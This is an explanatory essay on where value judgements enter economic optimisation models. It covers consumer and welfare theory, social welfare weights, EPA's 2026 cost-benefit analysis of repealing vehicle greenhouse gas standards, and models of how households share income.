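# Whose objectives count in economic optimisation models: consumers, households, firms and communities

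## Where value judgements enter a model of consumption

An economic optimisation model describes a decision as a search for the best option within limits, called constraints, such as a budget or a cap on emissions. The quantity the modeller maximises or minimises is called the objective function. Economists build these models for shoppers, couples, farms, firms, energy systems and the climate. The mathematics is much the same in each case, but the models differ in whose wants the objective function includes and how much weight each person's wants receive.

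Economists read the solution of a consumption model either as a description or prediction of what people or markets do (a positive reading) or as a statement of what would be best (a normative reading). Accurate predictions don't establish that the solution is best. A model of grocery shopping, for example, may forecast bread sales very well and still be a poor guide to what the shoppers ought to eat.

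For most of the last century, economists relied heavily on the distinction between facts and values. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that economics is "neutral as between ends". In *Homo Economicus, AIs, humans and rats*, Coyle (2017) calls the resulting habit the "separation protocol", under which economists supply the facts and leave the values to philosophers and politicians. Coyle objects that policy advice doesn't divide so neatly. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses in money, contains a judgement about whose gains matter and how much, and measuring them in money makes that judgement harder to see.

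### The textbook consumer

A consumer has an income m and faces prices p = (p₁, …, pₙ) for n goods. The problem is to choose quantities x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that

maximise u(x) subject to p·x ≤ m,

with no quantity below zero. Here p·x is the total bill, each price times each quantity, and u is the consumer's utility function.

Suppose a consumer has £20 to spend on two goods that each cost £1 per unit, and their utility is ln b + ln g, where b and g are the quantities bought and ln is the natural logarithm. Extra spending on the first good adds utility at the rate 1/b, and extra spending on the second adds it at the rate 1/g. If these rates differ, moving money to the good with the higher rate raises total utility, so the consumer does best by buying 10 units of each. With many goods and unequal prices, the last pound spent on each good the consumer buys still adds the same utility at the best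 bundle.

In current theory, u ranks bundles and does not measure happiness. Suppose a person can compare any two bundles, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and doesn't reverse the ranking over vanishingly small changes. Then some function gives a higher number to whichever bundle ranks higher. Many functions do this equally well. The product b × g ranks every pair of bundles exactly as ln b + ln g does and leads to the same purchases, though the best bundle scores 100 on the first and about 4.6 on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on preferences calls this an ordinal representation and distinguishes it from the older idea of utility as pleasure. An economist needs more information, usually about how the person chooses between gambles, to say that one gap in utility is twice the size of another. Even then, the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they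 are in Celsius.

Economists mostly infer how consumers rank goods from what they buy. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory on choices alone, an approach known as revealed preference. Its main test of consistency, the weak axiom, requires that someone who picks x when y is available doesn't pick y and reject x in another choice that includes both. Someone who passes a sufficiently strong version of the test behaves as if they were maximising a utility function.

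Sensible people fail this test, though. In an example from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Erna is at an acquaintance's house and can have either the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken the apple if the bowl had also held an orange. Her choices become consistent if the modeller describes the options more finely and treats "the last apple" and "an apple" as different things. But a modeller who may redescribe options at will can make anyone's choices consistent, and then the test rules nothing out. To justify the redescription, the modeller needs a view about which differences Erna has reason to care about, and can't get that view from her choices alone.

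False beliefs can also make people's choices differ from their preferences. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who takes poison when he could still elope with Juliet. If choice defines preference, Romeo prefers death to eloping, but he takes the poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead.

### From choice to welfare

None of this makes the chosen bundle good for the person who buys it. An economist needs three further premises to infer "it is better for her" from "she chose it". Her choice has to reveal her preference, which Romeo's does not. Her preference has to reflect her own good rather than somebody else's good or a duty. And she has to know enough about the options, which is doubtful if, for example, she buys a car without working out the fuel bill.

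Many economists hold the preference-satisfaction view, which says that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. "Satisfaction" here means only that the preferred thing happens. The person needn't feel satisfied, or even find out.

In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) accepts that people's actual preferences often rest on mistakes or on how a question is framed. Fumagalli also rejects defining welfare by "ideal" preferences, the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, because such a being might be so unlike the real person that its wishes have little to do with her good. Fumagalli defends a middle version, on which welfare consists in getting what one prefers on accurate information and after some consideration, both of which come in degrees.

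Fumagalli argues that economists can often work with a range when they can't identify a person's informed preferences exactly. Suppose a man would pay 12 for an air filter under one description and 18 under another. An economist can't determine its true value to him, but can still say that a filter costing 30 is a bad buy. Odd cases remain, such as a wish that comes true without the person ever knowing. Fumagalli replies that rival theories of welfare have hard cases too, and that informed preferences often do concern people's own lives. The view is also politically attractive because it leaves people largely to judge their own lives, and an official who wants to overrule someone has to identify a mistake she has made.

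In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen attacked the second premise, that preference tracks the person's own good. He distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, and ending the torture would improve your own life. If you feel no worse but think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which of the two motivated it, and Sen concluded that economists would need other evidence, including introspection and discussion.

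One all-purpose utility function cannot represent both what a person prefers and what they think it would be better to prefer, so Sen proposed a ranking of preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on Sen's essay, gives the example of a person who ranks lamb above a vegetarian dish but wishes they liked vegetarian food more. Sen's "rational fool" chooses with perfect consistency and has no use for such distinctions.

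Hausman disagrees with Sen about what "preference" means but reaches a similar conclusion. He defines a preference as a ranking that already takes into account everything the person thinks relevant, so someone who skips a party to keep a promise prefers, in this sense, to skip it. Because such preferences reflect promises and causes as well as self-interest, they are good for predicting choices but doubtful as a measure of welfare.

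Hausman also rejects the informed version of the view. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, he and Michael McPherson write that preferring x to y does not make x better for a person, "no matter what conditions one imposes on [her] preferences". Good information may lead a patient to prefer the better treatment, but the treatment is better because of what it does to her body. Hausman and McPherson instead treat preferences as evidence of welfare. If people aim to benefit themselves and judge well what benefits them, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them, whichever theory of welfare is right.

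Fumagalli answers that it is hard to check whether something is a sign of welfare without some theory of welfare, and adds that Hausman himself admits the two conditions often fail. Hausman thinks everyday knowledge is enough, such as the knowledge that health and enjoyment generally make a life go better. That seems right for easy cases but doesn't help where theories of welfare conflict.

Sen's objection still largely holds after this exchange. A donor who knows exactly what a gift will cost her may still give it, so better information does not turn a commitment into self-interest. Fumagalli counts preferences for self-sacrifice among the contested cases on which defenders of the view may differ. That is candid, but it gives economists no guidance wherever people act on principle.

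### Adding people up

When a model includes more than one person, the economist needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. The least demanding is Vilfredo Pareto's, under which an outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The rule is appealing because it doesn't require weighing one person's gains against another's losses, but it resolves few conflicts. If two hungry people have ten loaves to divide, every division that uses up the bread is efficient, including one that gives all ten to the same person.

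In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto rule. Kaldor's test counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* records two objections. First, the test can rank A above B and also B above A. Second, losers who aren't compensated are left worse off, while changes that benefit the rich pass easily because the rich can offer a lot for what they want.

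Abram Bergson and Samuelson introduced value judgements more openly, through the social welfare function, which combines many people's utilities into one ranking of outcomes. It is written W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)), where x now stands for a whole state of society. Boadway and Bruce (1984) describe the usual simplification, welfarism, in which only the utilities matter. Two states that give everyone the same utility therefore rank equally, even if one of them involved a broken promise or a stolen field.

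The most common social welfare function is a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, in which each u is a person's utility and each w is the welfare weight on it. John Harsanyi argued for this form in 1955. Suppose a planner ranks risky policies by their expected social welfare (the average over possible results, weighted by probability) and respects individuals' own preferences about those risks. Harsanyi proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his proof doesn't determine the weights.

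Weighting different people's utilities requires a common scale, which utility doesn't provide if it only ranks each person's options. Robbins thought that comparisons of utility between people were value judgements for which there was no evidence. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, treat the difficulty as an important objection to the preference-satisfaction view of well-being. They examine a reply, going back to Harsanyi, that relies on "extended preferences". These are roughly preferences between situations that include the tastes of the person in them, such as a preference for being a runner who hates smoking over being a smoker who loves it.

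Refusing to compare people also creates a problem for judgements about society. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no general rule can turn people's rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting three modest-looking conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. Coyle reads the theorem as a conflict between wanting a judgement about society and ruling out the comparisons that judgement needs.

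### Anna and Ben

Anna earns 80 and Ben earns 20. Anna cares only about her own consumption, a, and her utility is ln a. Ben cares about his consumption, b, and about clean air, and his utility is ln b + ln g, where g is spending on clean air. A planner pools the money and solves

maximise w_A ln a + w_B (ln b + ln g) subject to a + b + g = 100.

At the solution, the last unit of money adds the same amount to the weighted sum in each use, so w_A/a = w_B/b = w_B/g. Therefore the 100 divides in the proportions w_A : w_B : w_B.

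Equal weights on Anna and Ben give 33.3 to each of the three uses. Weights of 0.8 for Anna and 0.2 for Ben, in line with their earnings, give 66.7 to Anna's consumption, 16.7 to Ben's and 16.7 to clean air. Spending on clean air halves, although nobody's preferences have changed. Both results are Pareto efficient, as is any other division of the 100 that spends equal amounts on Ben's consumption and clean air, even one that gives Anna 98 and the other two uses 1 each. Ben's tastes explain why those two amounts are equal but have no bearing on how much goes to Anna.

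On a positive reading, the weights are estimates of influence. If Anna and Ben sat on a council whose budgets regularly came out near 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, then weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would fairly describe their influence, and the next year's budget could be used to test that description. On a normative reading, the same weights mean that a unit of Anna's utility matters four times as much as a unit of Ben's, a claim that no budget could support, however well the weights fit it.

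Value judgements enter the model in five places: whose utility is summed, what counts as their good, the welfare weights, what is an objective and what is a constraint, and the treatment of risk and time. The table gives the two results above, then some variations on the first four judgements.

| Version of the model | Anna's consumption | Ben's consumption | Clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
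| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Equal weights, with Carla in the sum (she consumes 20) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Equal weights, with ln g added to Anna's utility | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Equal weights, with Ben's utility halved | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with at least 30 for clean air | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| Separate budgets | 80 | 10 | 10 |

Carla lives downwind, earns nothing and has the same tastes as Ben. Cleaner air reaches her at no extra cost, so including her utility in the sum raises the best level of spending on clean air from 33.3 to 40. If the planner leaves her out, the smoke that reaches her is an externality, an effect on someone who has no say in the choice and is not paid for the effect.

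Now take Carla out again and suppose that Anna votes for clean air because she thinks it wrong that Ben should breathe smoke, although she gets no direct benefit herself. An economist who infers utility from votes might write hers as ln a + ln g, and clean air would then receive half the money. If Anna's concern is sympathy, there is a case for this, because cleaner air makes her own life better. If it is commitment in Sen's sense, the planner has counted the benefit to Ben twice, once in his utility and once in hers.

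The effect of equal weights depends on how the modeller writes the utilities, so equal weights are not neutral. Halving Ben's utility, ln b + ln g, leaves his ranking of options unchanged, but equal weights then give Anna 50. Choosing between the two versions means judging how a gain to Ben compares with a gain to Anna, and Ben's purchases cannot settle that.

The maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by the utility of whoever is worst off, is even more sensitive to how utility is measured. With the original utilities, it gives Anna 81.9 of the 100. If the planner measures the same money in hundreds, it gives her only 17.2. The change of unit subtracts a constant once from Anna's utility, which has one logarithm, and twice from Ben's, which has two, so Ben now appears worse off. Maximin requires utility levels that can be compared between people, which these formulas don't provide.

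A planner can also move clean air partly from the objective into a constraint. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a floor of 30 under g, Ben does better than without the floor. But the result is not Pareto efficient, because the 44 that now goes to the two things he cares about is split 14 and 30, and he would rather have 22 of each. Someone who thinks that people have a right to clean air may accept that loss, but someone who sees clean air as one good among others won't.

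The budget line also involves a value judgement, because writing a + b + g = 100 pools two people's earnings. If each spends only what they earn, Anna consumes 80 and Ben splits his 20 evenly between b and g. The pooled problem gives the same answer if Anna's weight is 8/9 and Ben's is 1/9. Climate modellers sometimes use weights in this way to build the market's distribution into a welfare sum.

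The shape of a logarithmic utility function determines how it treats risk. Someone with utility ln c gets the same expected utility from an even chance of 20 or 80 as from a sure 40, although the gamble pays 50 on average. The same curve can measure inequality if the two outcomes are instead the incomes of two people. Incomes of 20 and 80 give the same sum of logarithms as 40 each, so an equal split would be worth losing 20 per cent of the total. Anthony Atkinson popularised an index of inequality along these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that, in a plain sum of utilities, such a figure reflects only how quickly extra money loses its value to each person, not an objection to inequality as such.

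In 1967, Peter Diamond raised a related difficulty for Harsanyi. Suppose Anna and Ben both need the one free bed in a clinic, and a planner who maximises expected social welfare thinks it equally good for either to have it. The planner must then be indifferent between giving Anna the bed and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both of them a chance.

Models usually account for time with a discount rate, which gives utility less weight the later it arrives. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away is weighted at about 0.23 times the same benefit today, and at 1 per cent, about 0.61 times. If the spending on clean air mostly helps Ben's children, the choice between those two rates could affect g more than Anna's or Ben's tastes do.

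## A car buyer: the choice made or the savings missed

Dana is choosing between two versions of the same car. The efficient one costs $1,500 more and saves $200 a year in fuel for fifteen years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, those savings are worth about $2,390 today, so the efficient car looks like a gain of about $890. Dana buys the less efficient one. She may have given no thought to fuel, or she may dislike something about the efficient car that this calculation leaves out. An analyst has to decide which explanation is right before judging whether a rule pushing her into the efficient car would be good for her.

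The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the same problem on a national scale in February 2026, when it repealed its greenhouse gas standards for cars, vans and lorries. Manufacturers had been meeting the standards by making petrol vehicles more efficient and selling more electric ones. EPA also withdrew the legal basis for the standards, its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Its regulatory impact analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), gives net results for the repeal that range from a loss of $180 billion to a saving of $920 billion.

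In the final rule of the same title (2026), EPA says it did not rely on these numbers and based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act. The numbers are still the official account of who gains and who loses. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). A court challenge was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

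### EPA's four scenarios

EPA compared the years 2027 to 2055 with and without the standards. Without them, vehicles cost less to make and the country needs fewer electric chargers, but drivers spend more on fuel and repairs. The four scenarios differ in their assumed fuel prices and in how many years of fuel costs they include. A1 and A3 use the government's reference price forecasts, while A2 and A4 use its low-oil-price forecast, with crude oil at $47 a barrel instead of $91. A1 and A2 include fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life, while A3 and A4 include only the first 2.5 years.

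| Scenario | Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Net saving from repeal at 3% ($ billion) | Net saving from repeal at 7% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reference | Lifetime | −180 | 89 |
| A2 | Low | Lifetime | 250 | 320 |
| A3 | Reference | First 2.5 years | 790 | 600 |
| A4 | Low | First 2.5 years | 920 | 680 |

EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the repeal would save Americans "over $1.3 trillion". FactCheck.org, in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (2026), found that this figure counts only the savings, and EPA's tables support that finding. In A1, at 3 per cent, manufacturers spend $1,090 billion less on vehicle technology and the country spends $200 billion less on charging equipment, for a total of $1.29 trillion. EPA then subtracts $1,430 billion of extra fuel, repair, insurance, congestion and similar costs, and $40 billion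 of smaller items, which leaves the net loss of $180 billion. Officials' figure of more than $2,400 saved per vehicle also leaves out added costs such as fuel. It matches the low-oil-price scenarios, in which $1.14 trillion of avoided technology costs is spread over 472 million vehicles.

A1 and A3 assume the same cars and the same fuel use, but in A3 EPA counts only the first 2.5 years, which removes $970 billion of costs and turns the loss into a saving of $790 billion. The discount rate also matters, because the savings on technology come when a vehicle is new and the fuel bills come later. In A1, raising the rate from 3 to 7 per cent turns the loss into a gain. In 2055, the last year modelled, the repeal costs more than it saves in all four scenarios, by between $4.3 billion (A4) and $120 billion (A1).

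### Harms to people who aren't buying a car

EPA expects the repeal to add greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2055, but assigns them no monetary value. It argues in the final rule that even ending all emissions from American vehicles would change temperatures and sea levels by less than the margin of measurement error. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack interpret this as EPA's reason for leaving out climate damage. They reply that small changes from many policies add up, and that analysts should represent uncertainty about a harm rather than omit the harm.

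Their reply seems right. If eight billion people each lost $20, the loss would be too small for anyone to notice, but it would total $160 billion. EPA also treated the uncertain price of oil quite differently, running two forecasts for it.

The analysis also puts no dollar value on the health damage from fine particles and ozone. EPA says its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision, so it will report only the tonnes emitted until it trusts the modelling. Yet it did put a dollar value on congestion, noise and energy security, which also affect other people. According to FactCheck.org, EPA in 2024 valued the climate benefits of that year's new standards at $1.6 trillion and the health benefits of less particle pollution at $200 billion.

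By a rough calculation that ignores timing, the $250 billion saving in A2 disappears if each extra tonne does more than about $30 of damage, and the $920 billion saving in A4 disappears at about $111. Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, used $190 a tonne when they wrote to EPA about its draft analysis (Linn, Leard and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on the Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding*).

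### Inattention or hidden drawbacks

Economists mostly measure how much weight buyers give to fuel costs by looking at how car prices change when petrol prices do. Suppose a rise in petrol prices adds $1,000 to the remaining fuel bill of an inefficient used car and $600 to that of an efficient one. If buyers count every dollar, the inefficient car should lose $400 of value relative to the other. If it loses only $220, buyers are counting 55 per cent of the extra fuel cost.

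The EPA reviewed six studies of this general kind, whose preferred estimates run from 16 to 101 per cent. James Sallee and colleagues estimated 101 per cent for used cars. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated 16 to 39 per cent, using Hyundai and Kia's revisions to the fuel-economy ratings of some new models. The percentages also depend on the assumed discount rate. A higher rate makes future savings worth less today, so the same choices imply that buyers count more of their fuel costs.

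A low percentage doesn't tell us why buyers hold back. Suppose Dana will pay only for the first 2.5 years of savings, which are worth about $475, or a fifth of the total. That leaves $1,915 of savings that she won't pay for. Let h be the part of this gap that reflects real drawbacks of the efficient car, such as weaker acceleration or the nuisance of charging. A rule that puts her in the efficient car then changes her welfare by

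2,390 − 1,500 − h = 890 − h.

She gains $890 if there are no drawbacks and loses $1,025 if drawbacks explain the whole gap. She gains overall as long as drawbacks explain less than about 46 per cent of the gap.

EPA used both extremes. A1 and A2 follow its 2024 method and attribute the whole gap to a mistake, whereas A3 and A4 attribute all of it to drawbacks. EPA calls this "a form of a bounding exercise" and says both explanations probably apply.

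There is some evidence that efficient cars have drawbacks for buyers. Manufacturers have consistently told EPA that buyers will pay for only two or three years of fuel savings. When Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel ran experiments that gave car buyers better information about fuel costs, the buyers hardly shifted towards efficient cars. Leard, Linn and Zhou (2023) found that buyers would pay about three times as much for better performance as for a comparable improvement in fuel economy. A manufacturer that spends its engineering effort on saving fuel may therefore be giving up performance that buyers want more.

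But EPA supports its 2.5-year figure partly with the Hyundai and Kia study, which is hard to reconcile with A3. Only the fuel-economy ratings of those cars changed. Any drawbacks of driving them stayed the same, so they can't explain why prices moved so little when buyers learned the true fuel costs. Inattention can explain it, although the study covers only two brands, whose buyers may be unusual.

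Linn and colleagues complained that EPA's draft had misread Leard, Linn and Zhou. That paper's preferred estimate is 54 per cent, meaning the average buyer would pay $54 for $100 of lifetime fuel savings. The draft gave ranges reaching 73 and 77 per cent and described buyers as valuing fuel savings at close to their full worth. Linn and colleagues say the higher numbers came from appendix checks, one using outdated data and the other a 7 per cent discount rate when most buyers could borrow at 3 per cent or less. They calculate that 54 per cent corresponds to a seven-year payback period, and that EPA's 2.5-year period would correspond to 20 per cent.

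Their main argument is that the 54 per cent already reflects any dislike buyers had of fuel-saving technology. The paper studied new cars to which manufacturers had added such technology, including systems that shut down some of an engine's cylinders, so buyers who disliked it would have lowered the estimate. Hidden drawbacks therefore can't explain why buyers would stop at 2.5 years, and seven years is a minimum if buyers are also inattentive.

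This is a good argument about the petrol cars of the early 2010s, but it doesn't carry over easily to electric ones. Linn and colleagues object that EPA's 2.5-year figure seems to predate the rise of electric cars, but the same is true of their own 54 per cent figure. They also accept that most people would choose a petrol car over an electric car with the same lifetime cost. In its final analysis, EPA acknowledges that 2.5 years is at the low end of the evidence but says it has no reason to give one study prominence over the others.

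The comment also reports a simulation that compares the 2022 standards with those of 2012. When the model counted lifetime fuel savings and let manufacturers trade horsepower for efficiency, consumers gained $32 billion from the tighter standards and society gained $96 billion. Linn and colleagues then imitated EPA's method by holding horsepower fixed and counting fuel savings for only four years, the period their own data supported. With these changes, consumers lost $128 billion and society lost $59 billion.

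Holding horsepower constant matters because it may lead to double counting, a problem that Gillingham, Mark Jacobsen and Jason Schwartz all described to FactCheck.org. EPA's model requires manufacturers to preserve performance while they cut emissions, and counts the expense as a cost of the standards. A3 and A4 then exclude most of the fuel savings because, on their reasoning, buyers lose performance and other features. EPA answers that manufacturers would have improved performance further without the standards. That answer covers the forgone improvements, and the double-counting criticism doesn't apply to the inconvenience of charging a vehicle. But the criticism does weaken the case for excluding all fuel savings after 2.5 years.

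The studies from this group don't all favour tighter standards. EPA notes that Leard, Linn and Zhou found that better fuel economy slightly reduced consumer welfare once they allowed for lost performance. Leard, Linn and Springel (2025) found that the standards of 2012 to 2022 raised consumer welfare, because they estimated that buyers count only 22 per cent of fuel costs and so had much to gain. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, gives the public benefit in that study as $83 billion and argues that buyers' short-sightedness is what makes the standards worthwhile.

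Linn and McCormack's 2026 model estimates the drawbacks directly from people's car choices. It covers passenger vehicles from 2026 to 2050 and uses a 3 per cent discount rate. Consumers gain $717 billion from the repeal before fuel costs, mainly through lower prices, but lose $170 billion overall once fuel is included. Manufacturers gain $864 billion. Climate damage is $1.4 trillion, so society loses about $710 billion. The model leaves out air pollution and assumes that manufacturers don't let efficiency fall below its 2025 level.

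In this model, the repeal spares consumers hidden drawbacks worth $114 billion. EPA's 2.5-year rule would imply $665 billion. If we put EPA's figure into the model, the loss to society shrinks from $710 billion to about $160 billion. If we keep Resources for the Future's figure and ignore the climate, the repeal becomes a gain of about $690 billion, all of which goes to manufacturers. So in this model, climate damage determines whether the repeal is a net gain or a net loss, whichever view of car buyers is right.

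In EPA's analysis, which includes no climate damage, the view taken of car buyers can decide the result. A1 breaks even at 3 per cent if drawbacks explain about 19 per cent of the fuel costs that A3 drops. The share in Linn and McCormack's model is about 17 per cent, which would leave A1 close to zero. The two models cover different vehicles and years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that A1's loss of $180 billion isn't robust either.

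EPA assumes that manufacturers pass all their compliance costs on to buyers, so its analysis also gives buyers the savings from repeal. Linn and McCormack find that manufacturers would have absorbed much of the cost. For households, the two sets of results differ much more than the totals do.

### Whose judgement should count

Even complete evidence about Dana's motives wouldn't settle whether a public agency should act on her choice or on a corrected version of it.

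The traditional answer in economics is consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices determine what counts as good for them. EPA quotes White House guidance that "individual preferences of the affected population should be a guiding principle" in regulatory analysis. On a strict reading, Dana's purchase shows that the efficient car isn't worth $1,500 more to her. The standard therefore costs her $1,025, and A3 counts her fuel correctly.

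This view has merit because Dana knows how far she drives and whether she can charge a car at home, and EPA doesn't. Her neighbour Ed drives a quarter as much, so the efficient car would save him only about $600 over its life. A standard that makes him pay the extra $1,500 leaves him about $900 worse off, even if the car has no drawbacks and he has thought carefully about fuel. EPA's analysis describes an average buyer, which hides losses like Ed's.

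The principle gives A3 less support than it seems to. It concerns preferences, which a purchase doesn't always reveal. If Dana misread the fuel label, her purchase is no better a guide to her preferences than Romeo's poison was to his. EPA also didn't follow buyers' choices consistently. When it modelled sales of heavy lorries, it allowed for technologies that take up to ten years to pay for themselves, because haulage firms watch their fuel costs, but in A3 and A4 it still counted only 2.5 years of those firms' fuel. The "affected population" also includes people who breathe the exhaust or live with a hotter climate, and they have no say in which vehicle a buyer chooses.

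Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more careful way to rely on choices in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They observed that people often choose differently when only the presentation changes, such as the wording of a label or the order of the options. In their system, one option is better for a person than another if she never picks the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If her choice changes with the presentation, the economist cannot rank the two options, unless there is evidence that she misunderstood what she was choosing in one of the presentations. The economist may then discard the choice she made under that presentation.

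Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 500 gallons, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 250. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in 2008 that people tend to misjudge these savings. Suppose Dana would pay up to $475 extra for the more efficient of two cars when its fuel label gives miles per gallon, and up to $1,700 extra when the label gives fifteen years of fuel costs in dollars. The car actually costs $1,500 more, so she would buy it with the second label but not the first, and Bernheim and Rangel's method can't establish which car is better for her. If we can show that she misjudged the first label, we can exclude that choice, and the efficient car is better for her by their method.

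The two ends of EPA's "bounding exercise" come from opposite theories about buyers, not from choices that anyone made. Bernheim and Rangel would instead have EPA look for choices made under better conditions, and Allcott and Knittel's experiments come close to that. Their informed buyers still passed up efficient cars, so ignorance is probably not the main reason people do so, though informing buyers once may not overcome a habit of ignoring fuel. Someone also has to decide which choices to exclude, and two economists who disagree about what counts as a mistake will get different answers from the same purchases.

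Some economists justify correcting people's choices by the costs those choices impose on their later selves, called internalities by analogy with externalities. In the usual model of present bias, a person multiplies the value of everything that happens after today by a number β below one. If Dana pays the extra $1,500 today, she will choose the efficient car only if β times her later savings of $2,390 is more than $1,500, so β must be above about 0.63. The usual remedy is a tax or subsidy that offsets the part of the savings she ignores, which leaves her free to buy the less efficient car if she really prefers it.

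Inattention explains this case better than present bias does. For present bias to explain why Dana will pay only $475, β would have to be about 0.2, far lower than experiments usually find. If she buys the car on credit, she also pays most of the extra $1,500 later, which removes much of her reason to put off the expense. Inattention supports much the same tax, but it doesn't require an impatient Dana who exploits a patient one.

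Dana's choice also affects the car's next owner. A car usually outlasts its first owner's use of it, and the second owner then pays for the fuel it needs. If used-car prices fully reflected fuel costs, Dana would have a reason to consider that owner, because a car that uses more fuel would sell for less. But two of the studies that EPA reviewed found that buyers of older cars count only 26 to 30 per cent of future fuel costs. Leard, Linn and Springel also found that lower-income households undervalue fuel costs more than richer ones do. Correcting for this gap would therefore help lower-income households most if the gap is a mistake, but hurt them most if it reflects drawbacks of more efficient cars.

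Robert Sugden rejects the search for corrected preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe that beneath the real Dana there is a perfectly consistent one whose wishes an economist could recover. He proposes instead to judge economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, whether or not those wants are stable or wise. He addresses this proposal to citizens looking for terms they could all accept, not to a planner trying to make them better off.

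On this view, the $1,915 of fuel savings that Dana won't pay for is no reason to restrict her. EPA and its officials often describe the repeal similarly, as giving buyers more choice. But the standards applied to a manufacturer's average, so they mostly worked by changing prices and seldom removed a car from sale. In Linn and McCormack's model, the repeal makes both petrol and plug-in vehicles cheaper, which gives all buyers more opportunity, at least on the day they buy. In an earlier model from Resources for the Future (2025), replacing the 2024 standards with weaker ones makes petrol cars about $5,000 to $7,000 cheaper and electric cars about $3,700 more expensive. Some buyers then gain opportunities and others lose them, and Sugden's criterion provides no way to weigh the gains against the losses.

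Sugden's case for markets is also a case for deals that everyone involved wants to make. A farmer who loses a harvest to drought had no part in Dana's deal with the dealer and can't buy a cooler summer. So someone who agrees with Sugden could support a charge on emissions to protect the farmer, but still object to any rule meant to protect Dana from her own choice.

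## A couple: British child benefit and the household with one utility function

Dana bought her car alone, but many couples buy a car together and may disagree about how much speed or fuel economy is worth. Household surveys usually record what a couple bought, but seldom who wanted it or used it. For most of the twentieth century, economists dealt with this by treating each household as a single consumer with one utility function and one budget, which they now call the unitary household.

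Fay and George are a couple with £400 a week to spend, of which George receives £300 and Fay £100. A unitary model predicts their purchases x by maximising a household utility function u(x) subject to p·x ≤ 400. But u isn't Fay's utility function, and it needn't be George's either, so the economist has to explain where it comes from.

### Samuelson's consensus and Becker's head of household

In 1956 Samuelson offered an explanation in which family members agree on a ranking of outcomes, written H(u₁, u₂), that depends on how well each of them fares. They then pass money between them until H is as high as possible. H is a social welfare function for the family. Apps and Rees (2007), in *Household Models*, quote Samuelson's remark that the problems of home economics are "exactly of the same logical character as the general problem of government". He proved that if such an H exists, the family's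 total purchases behave like those of one consumer. The family can get the same result by dividing its money according to what he called a sharing rule and letting each member spend their part freely.

Gary Becker's version, from the 1970s, requires only one generous person. Suppose George cares about Fay's consumption as well as his own, and thinks the best split of the £400 is £240 for him and £160 for her. He therefore adds £60 to her £100. The household's spending then follows George's preferences, even if Fay is entirely selfish. She also has a reason to want a larger total, because George will share any increase with her.

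Later writers often treat Samuelson's and Becker's theories as the same, which Apps and Rees think is a mistake. Samuelson left open how a family reaches its consensus, and the process might involve a lot of conflict. Becker gave the household the preferences of its head. Apps and Rees report that some of their students say this fully describes the homes they grew up in.

### Income pooling

Suppose the government takes £20 a week from George and pays it to Fay. The total is still £400, so a household that maximises u(x) buys what it did before. In Becker's version, George now has £280 and Fay £120, and he reaches his preferred split by giving her £40 instead of £60. The transfer has an effect only if it leaves Fay with more than £160 of her own, because George then stops giving. Under Samuelson's consensus, money can flow either way, so the transfer has no effect even then.

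Economists call this prediction income pooling. For a given total income, a household's purchases don't depend on which member receives the money. If that is right, a government can't increase spending on children by paying a benefit to their mothers rather than their fathers.

Apps and Rees prefer to call the prediction "anonymity", because it isn't really about whether couples pool their money. A couple who share a bank account may still give the higher earner more say, and so fail the test. Spouses with separate accounts can also pass it. If Fay and George each pay part of the children's costs and £20 moves from him to her, she may pay £20 more towards the children and he £20 less. Passing the test therefore wouldn't confirm the unitary model, although failing it counts against the model.

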